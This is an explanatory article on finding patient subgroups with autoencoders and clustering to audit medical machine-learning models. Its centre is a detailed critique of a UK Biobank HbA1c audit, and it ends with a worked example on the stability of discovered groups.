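# Finding patient subgroups with learned representations to audit medical machine-learning models, and how far the groups can be trusted

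## Why models are audited by patient group, and how a network can propose the groups

Hospitals use machine-learning models to read scans, flag patients whose condition is worsening and estimate laboratory values. Developers usually summarise a model's quality in one figure, such as the percentage of test patients it classifies correctly, but that figure doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Auditors therefore repeat the measurement within groups of patients, mostly groups defined by information already in the records, such as sex, age or scanner type. Researchers have also tried to derive the groups from the data itself. A neural network compresses each patient's record or image to a short list of numbers, a clustering algorithm groups patients with similar lists, and the auditor measures the model's performance in each cluster.

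A model's overall accuracy can be high even when it performs poorly on one group of patients. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test patients correctly, and 100 of the 1,000 take a drug that changes how their scans look. The model is right for 45 of the 100 patients on the drug (45%) and 855 of the other 900 (95%). The developer reports an accuracy of 90%. The hospital's database doesn't record who takes the drug, so nobody can calculate the accuracy for each group from the database alone.

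How badly a group can fare behind a good average depends on its size. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give the lowest possible performance in a group as

S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall) / x

where x is the group's share of the test patients. The formula is what remains if every error falls on the group. With 90% accuracy overall, a group that makes up half the patients must still get at least 80%, a fifth of the patients at least 50%, and a tenth of them may get nothing at all. Walston and colleagues work the sum for Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product whose sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) averaged 84% in the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity among women could have been as low as 66%. Asian patients made up 14% of a typical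 dataset, and for them the floor is zero. These are arithmetical limits and not estimates of how the product performs. For sensitivity, strictly, x should be the group's share of the diseased patients.

### Reporting by group, and how often it is missing

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people. They write that the idea is simple, but that the design involves choices, some of which affect the results. The usual method is to split the test data by group and compute the metric for each group. The performance gap is the difference between a group's result and that of a stated comparison, either the rest of the patients or the best-performing group.

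Dividing patients by several attributes at once quickly produces small groups. A test set of 1,000 patients, split by two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups, leaves an average of 20 patients per group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a statistical method for evaluating models on groups with fewer than 25 observations, and notes that the shortage of data limits how far evaluators consider combined groups.

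A performance gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but the investigation may show that no model could have done better. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), even a model that does as well as possible in every group will generally not do equally well in all of them, because the groups differ in their data. If one group contains more borderline cases, for example, even the best model will make more errors there.

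Regulators have a fairly settled list of groups. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, calls for results broken down by patient characteristics (such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity), geographic site and data collection equipment. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written from inside the agency, adds disease subtype and the size and shape of lesions.

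Public documents often lack even the basic entries on that list. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public material on 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of those, 145 (28.7%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographic characteristics for the study population, but acknowledges that manufacturers may have given the agency more than the public summaries contain. The same limitation may apply to the first review. The market has since grown to 1,357 cleared devices, 1,059 of them in radiology (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

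The peer-reviewed literature does not fill this gap. Walston and colleagues collected 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 included patient counts by at least one of sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also included the product's performance in each group. Only eight included both for race or ethnicity. Reporting was not significantly better in more recent studies. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with results by age, sex or ethnicity, although three had results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment.

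### Groups that nobody recorded

Complete reporting on all these attributes would still miss the 100 patients in the invented example, because the attributes don't include their drug. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its name in the field. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that affect how a model performs. For instance, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, so a test set with only that label cannot show that a model misses one of the two.

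Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. The team used a public reproduction of a well-known chest X-ray classifier and a dataset of 112,120 films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The dataset had no label for drains, so the radiologist added one to the test set. The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

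About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, and these cases raised the network's average performance. The cases without a drain matter more clinically, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain has already received treatment. The network had probably learned to use the drain as a cue for the diagnosis. The comparison does not quite prove this, since the team also thought the labels on films with drains were more reliable, but the difference in performance between the two groups matters to a hospital whatever its cause.

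A radiologist found this group by eye, and the team then tested whether an algorithm could have found it. They used k-means, which divides points into k clusters and assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. Each point was the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its final output, with one list for each pneumothorax image in the test set. For each k from two to five, the team considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the pair with the largest difference in error rate. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. An auditor comparing the images in the two clusters would probably have noticed this difference.

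The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of limb and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, a group that a radiologist had already marked. Yet degenerative cases made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, too small a difference to point an auditor to the group. Clustering can only recover a group if the network represents its members differently from other cases. The pneumothorax test was lenient, because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

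Auditors need such methods even when patient records are detailed. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, point out that people record attributes that are meaningful to them, and that these may have little to do with how a model divides its inputs. When a chest X-ray model performs differently in men and women, the cause is often a factor correlated with sex, such as tubes and lines in the image, and an auditor who relies on recorded sex then reaches the wrong explanation.

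### Failures in combinations of attributes

A failure can also escape an audit when every relevant attribute is on file. Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022), in *Representational ethical model calibration*, who audited a model of blood sugar in the British research cohort UK Biobank, give the example of a model that does better in young women than in men, and worse in elderly women. With invented accuracies and four groups of equal size, it looks like this:

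| | Young | Elderly | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both sexes | 85% | 75% | 80% |

An audit by sex finds no gap, while an audit by age finds one but understates how poorly the model performs on elderly women and wrongly suggests that it also performs worse on elderly men. If accuracy were 70% for young men and 90% for elderly men, the age gap would disappear too. An auditor who checked one attribute at a time would then pass a model with a 20-point gap between young and elderly patients of each sex.

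Checking every combination of attributes is difficult because 20 yes/no attributes already have more than a million combinations (2²⁰), most of which will contain no patients. Combinations still matter in practice. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) used named features to search for weak spots in a model of patient deterioration, and nine of the 13 groups they report need more than one feature to define them. A learned representation is another way to reduce the number of candidates. It places patients who are alike in many respects near one another, so the auditor needs to examine only a few dozen neighbourhoods.

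### Autoencoders and the latent space

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder takes a patient's data x, which may be a few dozen measurements or the pixels of an image, and reduces it layer by layer to a short list of numbers z. The narrow layer that holds z is the bottleneck. The decoder takes z and produces x̂, a reconstruction with as many entries as the original. Training adjusts both halves so as to lower the reconstruction loss, commonly the mean squared error over the n patients:

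L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

Training needs no diagnosis as a target and does not use the audited model's errors. Because z is too short to hold a copy of x, the network can lower the loss only by exploiting regularities in the data. For example, weight, body-mass index and body fat tend to rise and fall together, so one number can capture much of the information in all three.

The latent space is the space containing the lists z. If each list has two numbers, the space is a plane, and an auditor can plot every patient on it. Patients who are close together have similar reconstructions, which usually means their data are similar. But the distances have no clinical unit, and minimising the loss mainly preserves the features that account for most of the variation in the input. A chest drain covers so little of an X-ray that an autoencoder can reconstruct the image tolerably well without it. In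 that case z contains no information about the drain, and clustering z cannot recover it.

For this reason, auditors also take representations from other networks. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the audited classifier's own features, which at least reflect what it responds to. Bissoto and colleagues combined the classifier's predictions with features from an image-and-text model that was not trained on medical data.

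Researchers first used patient representations for purposes other than auditing. Deep Patient, which Miotto, Li and colleagues published in 2016, turned hospital records into representations to predict patients' future health. *Deep Representation Learning of Electronic Health Records to Unlock Patient Stratification* (Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2020) applied an autoencoder called ConvAE to the records of 1,608,741 patients in New York and clustered the resulting representations to look for disease subtypes.

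### Cutting the space into groups

A common way to divide a latent space is the Gaussian mixture model. It describes the density of patients at a point z as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds:

p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here μₖ is the centre of cloud k, the matrix Σₖ gives its width and tilt, and the weight πₖ is the share of patients it accounts for. The weights add up to one. A fitting algorithm starts from a guess and adjusts the centres, shapes and weights until it can barely improve the match between the clouds and the data. The probability that a patient belongs to cloud k is πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ) / p(z), and each patient goes to the cloud with the highest probability.

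The analyst has to choose K. With K set to 50 the algorithm will deliver 50 groups from data that contain 50 clumps, and it will also deliver them from one smooth cloud that contains no clumps whatever. Some check on the result is therefore necessary, and the usual one is the silhouette score. For patient i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other members of the same cluster. Compute also the average distance to the members of each other cluster, and let b(i) be the smallest of these averages. Then

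s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

which lies between −1 and 1. A patient at an average distance of 2 from fellow members and 5 from the nearest other cluster scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. With distances of 4 and 4.4 the score is 0.09, and it turns negative when the other cluster is the closer one. The mean over all patients is the score of the whole clustering.

A mean silhouette score near zero indicates that the clusters run into one another. A high mean is weaker evidence of separate groups than it seems. Suppose patients are spread evenly along a line and an algorithm cuts the line in the middle. Patients at the cut score zero, but most of the others are much closer to their own half than to the other, so the mean is about 0.63. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so an analyst who picks K by the best silhouette score can never conclude that there is only one group.

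### The procedure and the questions it leaves open

Put together, these tools make a procedure of four steps, which most of the published audits follow with variations.

1. Represent. A trained network turns each patient's data into a point in a latent space.
2. Cluster. A Gaussian mixture model, k-means or a similar method divides the points into groups. Papers call the results slices, blindspots or subpopulations; "discovered group" covers them all, as against a "metadata group", which comes from a recorded attribute such as sex or scanner view.
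3. Measure. The auditor computes the audited model's performance in each discovered group and compares it with the rest of the patients or with the best group.
4. Describe. The auditor looks for what the members share, by comparing their recorded attributes with everyone else's or by looking at their images.

The last step makes a result usable, since a hospital cannot act on knowing only that its model does badly in "cluster 22". This step can also fail, especially when the method has worked as intended and found something that nobody recorded.

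How far a discovered group can be trusted depends on three things. The first is whether the groups are separate, with few patients between them, or whether the algorithm has drawn borders across a continuum. The second is whether the groups are stable, meaning that the same patients end up together when the analyst reruns the method with a new random seed, a new sample or a different setting. Researchers often measure stability with the adjusted Rand index, which quantifies agreement between two groupings. The third is whether the group's performance gap replicates in data not used to find the group. If a method produces 50 clusters, the worst will look bad partly by chance, and fresh data are the surest way to find out how much of the gap was due to chance.

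The answers can differ for the same group. Patients over 80 do not form a separate group, since nothing divides them from patients of 79, but any hospital can identify them again, and a gap in their care may well replicate. A group that isn't separate can therefore still be a useful warning, provided that nobody presents it as a distinct kind of patient. Men and women may fall into two clean clusters that reappear on every run, with no difference in the model's performance between them. If a group dissolves on the second run, the auditor can no longer say which patients the gap belonged to, so nobody can test whether it replicates.

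## An autoencoder audit of a blood-sugar model in UK Biobank

In 2022 Carruthers and colleagues, most of them at University College London, applied all four steps to the records of 200,000 people and then tried to repair the model they had audited. They call the procedure representational ethical model calibration. Their paper makes a general argument for auditing models by discovered group and reports one experiment. In the Methods section, they raise serious doubts about the groups they found.

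### Equal accuracy for every kind of patient

The paper argues, from an idea of fairness it traces to Aristotle, that medicine owes each patient the best outcome that patient can achieve. Evidence-based medicine derives its rules from averages over large populations and treats differences between individuals as noise. Such a rule may suit some patients badly, and a trial that reports only averages will not reveal this. The paper calls this a matter of epistemic equity because it concerns the knowledge behind a decision rather than, for example, the cost of treatment or the distance to a clinic.

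They define an equitable model as one whose fidelity, meaning its accuracy on whatever metric suits the task, is as high as possible for everyone. When equal accuracy is possible, equity means equal accuracy. If some limit outside anyone's control makes one group harder to predict, equity means that the model falls short of the attainable maximum by the same amount in every group. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 95% in young patients and 85% in old ones. A model that achieves 90% and 80% is equitable, but one that achieves 85% in both is not, since it falls ten points short in the young and none in the old.

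The paper defines a patient's identity as any set of replicable distinguishing characteristics that matters in the clinical setting. These may be social, physiological or pathological, and the paper does not limit their number or kind in advance. It argues that the people most at risk may be those who fall between the familiar categories, so it uses representation learning to find "rich yet succinct descriptions of the population". The auditor measures the model's fidelity across those descriptions, responds to any shortfall by collecting data, changing the model or restricting its use, and repeats the cycle until the result meets an agreed standard. "Calibration" here means comparing actual with ideal performance. In statistics it usually means, more narrowly, that events with a predicted probability of 20% should happen 20% of the time.

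In practice, nobody knows the attainable maximum. The authors reason that if a representation model can pick out a distinct group, the group's features are learnable, so the shortfall is potentially fixable. This doesn't follow, because a network may recognise 85-year-olds perfectly from their records while their blood sugar may still be hard to predict from the same records. The authors partly concede this when they add that closer examination may find the shortfall impossible to fix.

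Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* that such gaps are not unfair when the outcome is simply harder to predict in certain patients, although developers should document them and may have to restrict the model's use. They recommend that developers ask clinicians which gaps are of this kind. This is difficult for a discovered group, because someone first has to tell the clinician who is in it.

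### The model and its errors

The audited model estimates HbA1c, a measure of how much haemoglobin in the blood has sugar attached. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the preceding weeks, and the threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 48 mmol/mol. The team built the model for the demonstration, using 150,000 complete records for training and 50,000 for validation. The variables included sex, age, smoking, ethnicity and the Townsend index of deprivation, along with measurements such as haemoglobin, weight and body fat, and diagnoses such as high blood pressure and asthma. The team withheld the diagnosis of diabetes from the model, a network with three hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 units, which estimated HbA1c from the remaining variables.

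The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 6.099 in the training records and 6.097 in the validation records. HbA1c varies more in some groups than in others, above all in people with diabetes, and the team did not want a group to look badly served for that reason alone. They therefore divided the error by a figure intended to reflect each group's own variability. The resulting normalised error was 0.169 overall in both sets of records, and it differed between groups:

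| Group | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Men | 0.186 | 0.187 |
| Non-smokers | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| Smokers | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| Less deprived | 0.156 | 0.158 |
| More deprived | 0.187 | 0.185 |

In the validation records, the error was 24% higher in men than in women, 17% higher in more deprived people and 10% higher in smokers. The gaps are nearly the same in both columns, so they are not specific to the training records. An ordinary audit that compares errors by recorded attribute is enough to find them.

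The gaps are harder to interpret, because the normalisation probably did not work as intended. The authors describe the divisor as the group's average root mean square error, which would ordinarily be the error of a model that always guesses the group's mean. But dividing the raw error (6.099) by the normalised one (0.169) gives a divisor of 36 mmol/mol, and HbA1c is very unlikely to vary that much around its mean when most people are below 48. If it did, the network would also have explained 97% of the variation in HbA1c (1 − 0.169²) without knowing who had diabetes. A typical HbA1c level in a healthy adult is about 36, so the team may have divided by the mean level instead, in which case the normalised errors do not adjust for how much HbA1c varies within each group.

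This matters because HbA1c values vary widely among people with diabetes, and the network had no input identifying them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its typical error is 4 units for people without diabetes and 15 for people with it, in every group. The root mean squared error would then be 4.9 in a group where 4% have diabetes and 5.7 in a group where 8% do. The second group's error is 16% higher, even though the network is equally accurate in both groups for people with diabetes and for people without it.

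In the UK Biobank data, diabetes was more common in men, smokers and more deprived people, the same groups that had larger errors. A doctor can still conclude from the gaps that the estimates for men are less dependable on average. But the gaps do not establish that the network learned less about men than it could have, which the paper's definition of inequity requires. Reporting errors separately for people with and without diabetes would have helped to distinguish this from the effect of higher diabetes rates.

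### Fifty groups on a plane

To search for subgroups beyond those defined by recorded attributes, the researchers trained an autoencoder with layers of 8 and 4 units, a bottleneck of 2 and a mirror-image decoder. The bottleneck reduced each participant to two numbers. The researchers chose two so that they could plot each participant as a point on a plane, and they acknowledge that two numbers were unlikely to hold all the information.

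The most visible division on the plane is by sex, probably because weight, body fat and haemoglobin all differ between women and men, so a network that encodes sex can rebuild several variables at once. Encoding an uncommon diagnosis in the two numbers reduces the autoencoder's loss much less, because the team scaled the variables with many possible values to a common spread but did not scale yes/no variables. A diagnosis that affects 5% of people then has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, compared with 1 for age or weight. Ignoring the diagnosis completely therefore raises the loss only about a twentieth as much as ignoring age would. So the plane probably contains little information about rarer illnesses, even though the team wants an audit to be free to consider any characteristic.

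A Gaussian mixture model with 50 components then divided the plane into groups averaging 3,000 training and 1,000 validation participants. The team examined the five largest groups in the worst-performing quarter, numbered 22, 2, 41, 33 and 23. These groups tended to have high HbA1c.

The paper reports that fidelity varied more widely across the discovered groups than across the "basic features of ethical concern", and reached lower values. But the caption to a bar chart of the same groups describes "mostly even performance across groups". Both statements can be true if fidelity is similar in most groups and much lower in a few, but the text and tables give no range that would let readers check this.

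The reported Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality, gives a rough idea of how much the groups differ. It equals the average difference between two randomly chosen members divided by twice the mean, so zero means that all are equal. Across the discovered groups it was 0.16 for normalised error, so two groups picked at random differ on average by about 32% of the average group's error. The gap between men and women is about 21% of the overall error. By this comparison, the paper's claim that the discovered groups vary more is correct.

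But this is weak evidence for the autoencoder. Almost any division into 50 groups will show more variation than a division into two, because each half averages out the better and worse results within it, and smaller groups vary more by chance. A fairer comparison, which the team did not try, would have used 50 groups made from recorded attributes, such as two sexes by five age bands by five levels of deprivation. If those groups had also shown a Gini coefficient of 0.16, an auditor could have got the same warning from groups that any clinician understands.

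Carruthers and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, they wrote that one cannot assume that an audit by familiar single features will reveal shortfalls in unfamiliar composite groups. In the published paper, they wrote that such an audit cannot reveal them. The experiment supports at most the earlier claim, because an audit by body-mass index or blood pressure might also have revealed the five worst groups they examined, and they do not report errors broken down by either measure.

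### Tests that almost any grouping would pass

The team used permutation tests to find out what set the five groups apart. To test whether age distinguishes group 22, for instance, they shuffled the ages among all participants 1,000 times and counted how often a group of that size had a mean as unusual as the real one. If this almost never happens, the group's mean age differs from everyone else's by more than chance would produce. The team tested each variable in each group this way, and 85 of the 110 results were significant after correction for the number of tests.

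We learn little about the groups from this result, because the mixture model formed them from a compressed version of participants' data, probably including many of the same variables. If we sorted people by age and split them into five bands, a test would confirm that the bands differ in mean age, wherever we made the cuts and whether or not any model performed badly in one of the bands. Similarly, different regions of the plane contain people with different data because the autoencoder arranged them that way.

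The size of the study makes significance even easier to reach. If ages have a standard deviation of eight years, a group of 3,000 people differs significantly from the rest when its mean age differs by about four months. The tests also give neither the size nor the direction of a difference. Of the 35 p-values in the paper, 31 are 0.0010, the lowest value that 1,000 shuffles can produce, so readers can't use them to rank the variables. Group 22 differs from other participants in blood pressure, smoking, body-mass index, HbA1c and age, but the tests don't show whether its members are older or younger. The paper includes maps of the plane coloured by individual variables and notes that interpreting the tests requires knowledge of the field, but a table of group means would have been more useful to a hospital.

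### Whether the autoencoder saw the answer

The audited model predicts HbA1c, so it matters whether the autoencoder also had HbA1c as an input. Carruthers and colleagues do not list the autoencoder's inputs. They list HbA1c among the dataset's variables and describe the autoencoder as compressing "the data", which could mean that HbA1c was included. In the discussion, they remark that a representation model does not require the target label, but this is a general point about the method and doesn't show whether they excluded HbA1c here.

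The reported counts also leave it unclear whether the team used the two withheld variables, HbA1c and the diabetes diagnosis, to draw the map. A network of the stated shape with 753 adjustable parameters must have 20 inputs. The 110 permutation tests over five groups imply 22 variables (the Methods section has 25), which would fit the 20 inputs plus the two withheld variables. So the team probably included both in the tests.

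If HbA1c was an input to the autoencoder, the audit is partly circular. For people whose HbA1c is 70, a model without their diabetes status might estimate 40. An autoencoder given the value of 70 can place these people near one another, and the mixture model will then produce a group with a large error simply because its members have unusual values of the target. We would then expect high HbA1c in the worst groups, but we would also expect it without any circularity, because older and heavier people tend to have higher and more variable HbA1c.

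An auditor who has the outcome for everyone can use a map that requires each patient's true HbA1c to understand past errors, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the estimate for a new patient. The doctor would need the patient's true HbA1c to place them on the map, and anyone who had that value would not need the estimate. Including the diabetes diagnosis in the map causes a milder problem. The team withheld the diagnosis from the audited network, so the map could expose a failure that the network could not have avoided.

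### What the authors concede about the groups

The authors computed silhouette scores for different numbers of components, and the mean score tended to fall as the number rose, which favours the fewest groups. They concluded that the clusters were not well separated. They chose 50 groups to capture the population's diversity while keeping enough people in each to measure, not because the data formed 50 clumps. They defend the cuts by arguing that points close together on the plane should have something in common.

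That defence is reasonable if the groups are only used to divide a continuum and locate the largest errors. But the argument for the framework is about distinct subpopulations, and there was no evidence in the data for 50 of them.

The authors write that autoencoder representations are subject to random variation, so the method is not guaranteed to find meaningful subpopulations. Finding consistent ones would require representations that are better "disentangled", meaning that each number tracks one underlying factor instead of a mixture of several.

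This concession matters more than its place in the Methods section suggests. The paper defines identity by replicable characteristics, and infers that a network can learn to recognise a group because the group is replicable. A second training run could have begun to test whether the 50 groups meet that definition. The team repeated the repair experiment ten times but reported only errors and Gini coefficients from the repeats. They did not use the adjusted Rand index or any other measure to compare group membership across retrained autoencoders, so readers cannot tell whether the people in group 22 would be together on a second map.

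The experiment does offer some evidence that, once the map is fixed, the general unevenness carries over to 50,000 other participants. The Gini coefficient was 0.1594 in the training records and 0.1595 in the validation records, and the groups that did worse in training, taken together, also did worse in validation. The paper doesn't state whether the map was fitted without the validation participants, and its text and tables contain no validation error for any single group.

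All these people come from one cohort. The paper describes UK Biobank as a conservative test because its narrow recruitment leaves out some of the variety of real clinical practice, so the gaps may well be wider in a hospital. But a more varied set of patients would also give the autoencoder different data to compress, which could change the map as well as the gaps.

### The attempted repair

The team then tried to improve the model for the groups with large errors. They labelled a group "under-served" if its normalised error was above the median, added extra copies of its members to the training data, and retrained the network. They did this for all the under-served groups together, because they had found in earlier trials that doing it for individual groups could make results even worse for groups that were already badly off.

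The median rule alone can never end the cycle of audit and repair, because half of the groups are always above the median, even when the model's errors differ only trivially between groups.

The results for the validation records, averaged over ten runs, were as follows. A plus sign means that the error grew.

| | Mean change | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all participants | +0.042 | 0.047 |
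| Error, better-served groups | +0.081 | 0.067 |
| Error, under-served groups | −0.027 | 0.030 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.012 | 0.032 |

The repair lowered error for the under-served groups but raised it three times as much for the others, which included some of the largest groups. Overall error rose by about a quarter from 0.169. The difference in error between the two sets of groups shifted by 0.108 in favour of the under-served, three times the gap between men and women. Unless the under-served groups began more than 0.108 behind, the repair put them ahead and left the other groups under-served instead.

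The Gini coefficient fell by an average of 0.012 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.032. If the runs followed a bell curve, performance would have become less even in about one run out of three. The uncertainty of the ten-run average is about 0.010 (0.032 divided by the square root of ten), barely smaller than the drop itself. By the same calculation, the changes in error for the two blocks are probably real. The authors acknowledge that the improvement in the Gini coefficient was not consistent and that the general loss of accuracy would probably offset any gain in equity. They also found that gaps persisted between groups they had not targeted, such as men and women.

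Whether such a repair counts as progress depends partly on the aim. Hoche and colleagues distinguish an egalitarian aim, to shrink the gap between the best-served and worst-served patients, from a maximin aim, to improve results for the worst-served as much as possible, whatever happens to the gap. The Gini coefficient suits only the egalitarian aim, because it can fall even when everyone's estimates get worse, as long as accuracy becomes more equal across patients.

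Anticipating objections to their repair, Carruthers and colleagues say they meant to show how audit and repair fit together, not to propose the best method. They argue that knowledge about patients is not a fixed quantity to be shared out, so only remedies that add information could plausibly improve both equity and overall accuracy. One is to collect data from the patients the model serves worst. Another is to create artificial training examples, as *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation* does for brain scans. That paper likewise warns that rebalancing towards one subpopulation may reduce performance elsewhere.

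Evidence from hospital records supports them on this point. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission from three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. They compared ordinary training with alternatives including balanced sampling, a separate model for each group, and training that focuses on whichever group the model performs worst on. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives did better than ordinary training for every group, although balanced sampling made one model's predicted risks more accurate for Black patients. They conclude that further improvement may require more data or less noisy prediction problems.

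Their groups came from recorded age, sex, race and ethnicity. The disappointing repair in UK Biobank therefore fits a general weakness of resampling and is not evidence against discovered groups as such. The authors defend every other component in a similar way. They prescribe no particular autoencoder, clustering method or metric, and they describe the combination as their innovation. A poor result from one component therefore does not refute the framework, but their paper contains no case in which the combination found a stable group, explained who was in it and improved its care.

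### Later uses of the framework

Like the framework, some later evaluations of brain-imaging models address equity, but they use groups that a second team could reconstruct. *VASARI-auto* (2024), a paper on the automated description of brain tumours on MRI, reports results by sex and decade of age in its section on "equitable calibration", so its groups come from recorded attributes.

*Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (Foulon, Gray and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the UK Biobank study, proposes assessing how well models outline strokes on brain scans for each demographic group and type of lesion. To balance their 3,563 training scans, the researchers assigned each lesion to the published anatomical pattern it overlapped most. Another hospital could use the same patterns to sort its own scans into comparable groups.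 To do this with an autoencoder's clusters, it would need the trained autoencoder and the fitted mixture model.

The closest successor is *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026), again with authors from the earlier team. It examined 18 publicly available models that outline brain tumours. The researchers tested the models on patients from two American hospitals and analysed 576 of those patients. They also released a free dashboard that lets others run the same analyses without writing code.

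One of their results supports the premise that recorded attributes are not enough. Six of these, including age, sex, tumour grade and the extent of surgery, explained 2% to 28% of the variation in performance, depending on the metric. Also accounting for which patient and which model each result came from raised the figure to 42% to 85%, and the patient mattered more than the model. Some patients are evidently hard for most of the 18 models for reasons that the six attributes don't capture. Those reasons may be simple, such as the size or shape of the tumour.

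To look for such patients, Ruffle and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with two standard tools. Principal component analysis summarised each tumour's outline in a few numbers, and an algorithm called UMAP combined these with the recorded attributes and placed similar patients close together on a plane. The team then blurred each patient's point into a small patch and tested at each location whether the presence of patients was associated with better or worse performance. The regions that passed the test became the groups. This avoids the arbitrary choice of 50 groups, but every region was selected because its result was unusual, so its performance gap needs checking in other patients.

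The team left the performance scores out of the map to avoid circularity. But the map includes the reference tumour outlines that the team scored the models against, so it still contains the target. As with a map that includes HbA1c, an auditor can use it to study past errors but can't place a new patient on it until the correct answer is known. The hospital of origin is also an input, so the map can separate the two hospitals' patients from the start, and the team did not look for groups in one hospital and test them in the other. All but 55 of the 576 patients had the same diagnosis.

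The team found significant regions for all four tumour measurements they examined, and patients inside these regions differed from the rest in a mixture of attributes. They report the sizes of these differences, an improvement on the 2022 work, which gave only p-values, but the map was again built partly from these attributes. As a check, they rebuilt the map with three other UMAP settings, and each produced between three and eight significant regions. They interpret this as a sign of robustness but do not report whether the same patients fell into the regions each time.

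## Why two runs can return different groups: a worked example

Carruthers and colleagues did not check whether a retrained autoencoder would have grouped the same people together. A small invented example shows how two runs can put different people in a group but produce the same performance gap for the model.

Suppose patients differ only in the severity of their illness, x, which is spread evenly from 0 (mild) to 1 (severe). The audited model's error rate is 0.05 + 0.20x, so it rises from 5% for the mildest cases to 25% for the most severe. The auditor doesn't know any of this. She trains an autoencoder with a bottleneck of one number and splits the patients into two groups with 2-means (k-means with k = 2).

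In run A, the number in the bottleneck happens to equal x. 2-means puts the border halfway between the average positions of the two groups. With a border at c, the averages are c/2 and (1 + c)/2, and their midpoint is (1 + 2c)/4. This equals c only when c = 0.50, so the border falls at 0.50.

In run B, the auditor retrains the autoencoder with a new random seed, and the bottleneck number is now x². It carries the same information, since its square root is x, but it spaces the patients differently. Patients at x = 0 and 0.1 are now 0.01 apart, while patients at 0.9 and 1 are 0.19 apart. If the border is at x = c, the average of x² is c²/3 below it and (1 + c + c²)/3 above it. The border's new position, c², must be midway between these averages, so c² = (1 + c + 2c²)/6. This simplifies to 4c² − c − 1 = 0, which gives c = (1 + √17)/8, or about 0.64.

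| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Number learned by the autoencoder | x | x² |
| Cut on the severity scale | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Patients in the severe group | 50% | 36% |
| Error in the milder group | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Error in the severe group | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Performance gap | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |

The 14% of patients with severity between 0.50 and 0.64 change groups, but the gap in error rate is 0.10 in both runs. When patients are spread evenly over the scale, a border at any severity c gives two groups whose average severities differ by (1 + c)/2 − c/2 = 1/2. The error rate rises by 0.20 over the full scale, so the gap is 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.10. The two gaps would differ somewhat if patients were spread unevenly or the error rate did not rise in a straight line. An auditor would correctly conclude from either run that the model does worse on sicker patients. But a hospital that double-checked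 the model's output for everyone in the "severe group" would include a patient at 0.60 after run A and leave out the same patient after run B.

### Measuring the agreement between two groupings

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next. Analysts therefore compare pairs of patients. The Rand index R is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. Some agreement arises by luck, and the adjusted Rand index subtracts it:

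ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the average value of R when patients are assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1, random ones score about 0, and negative values are possible.

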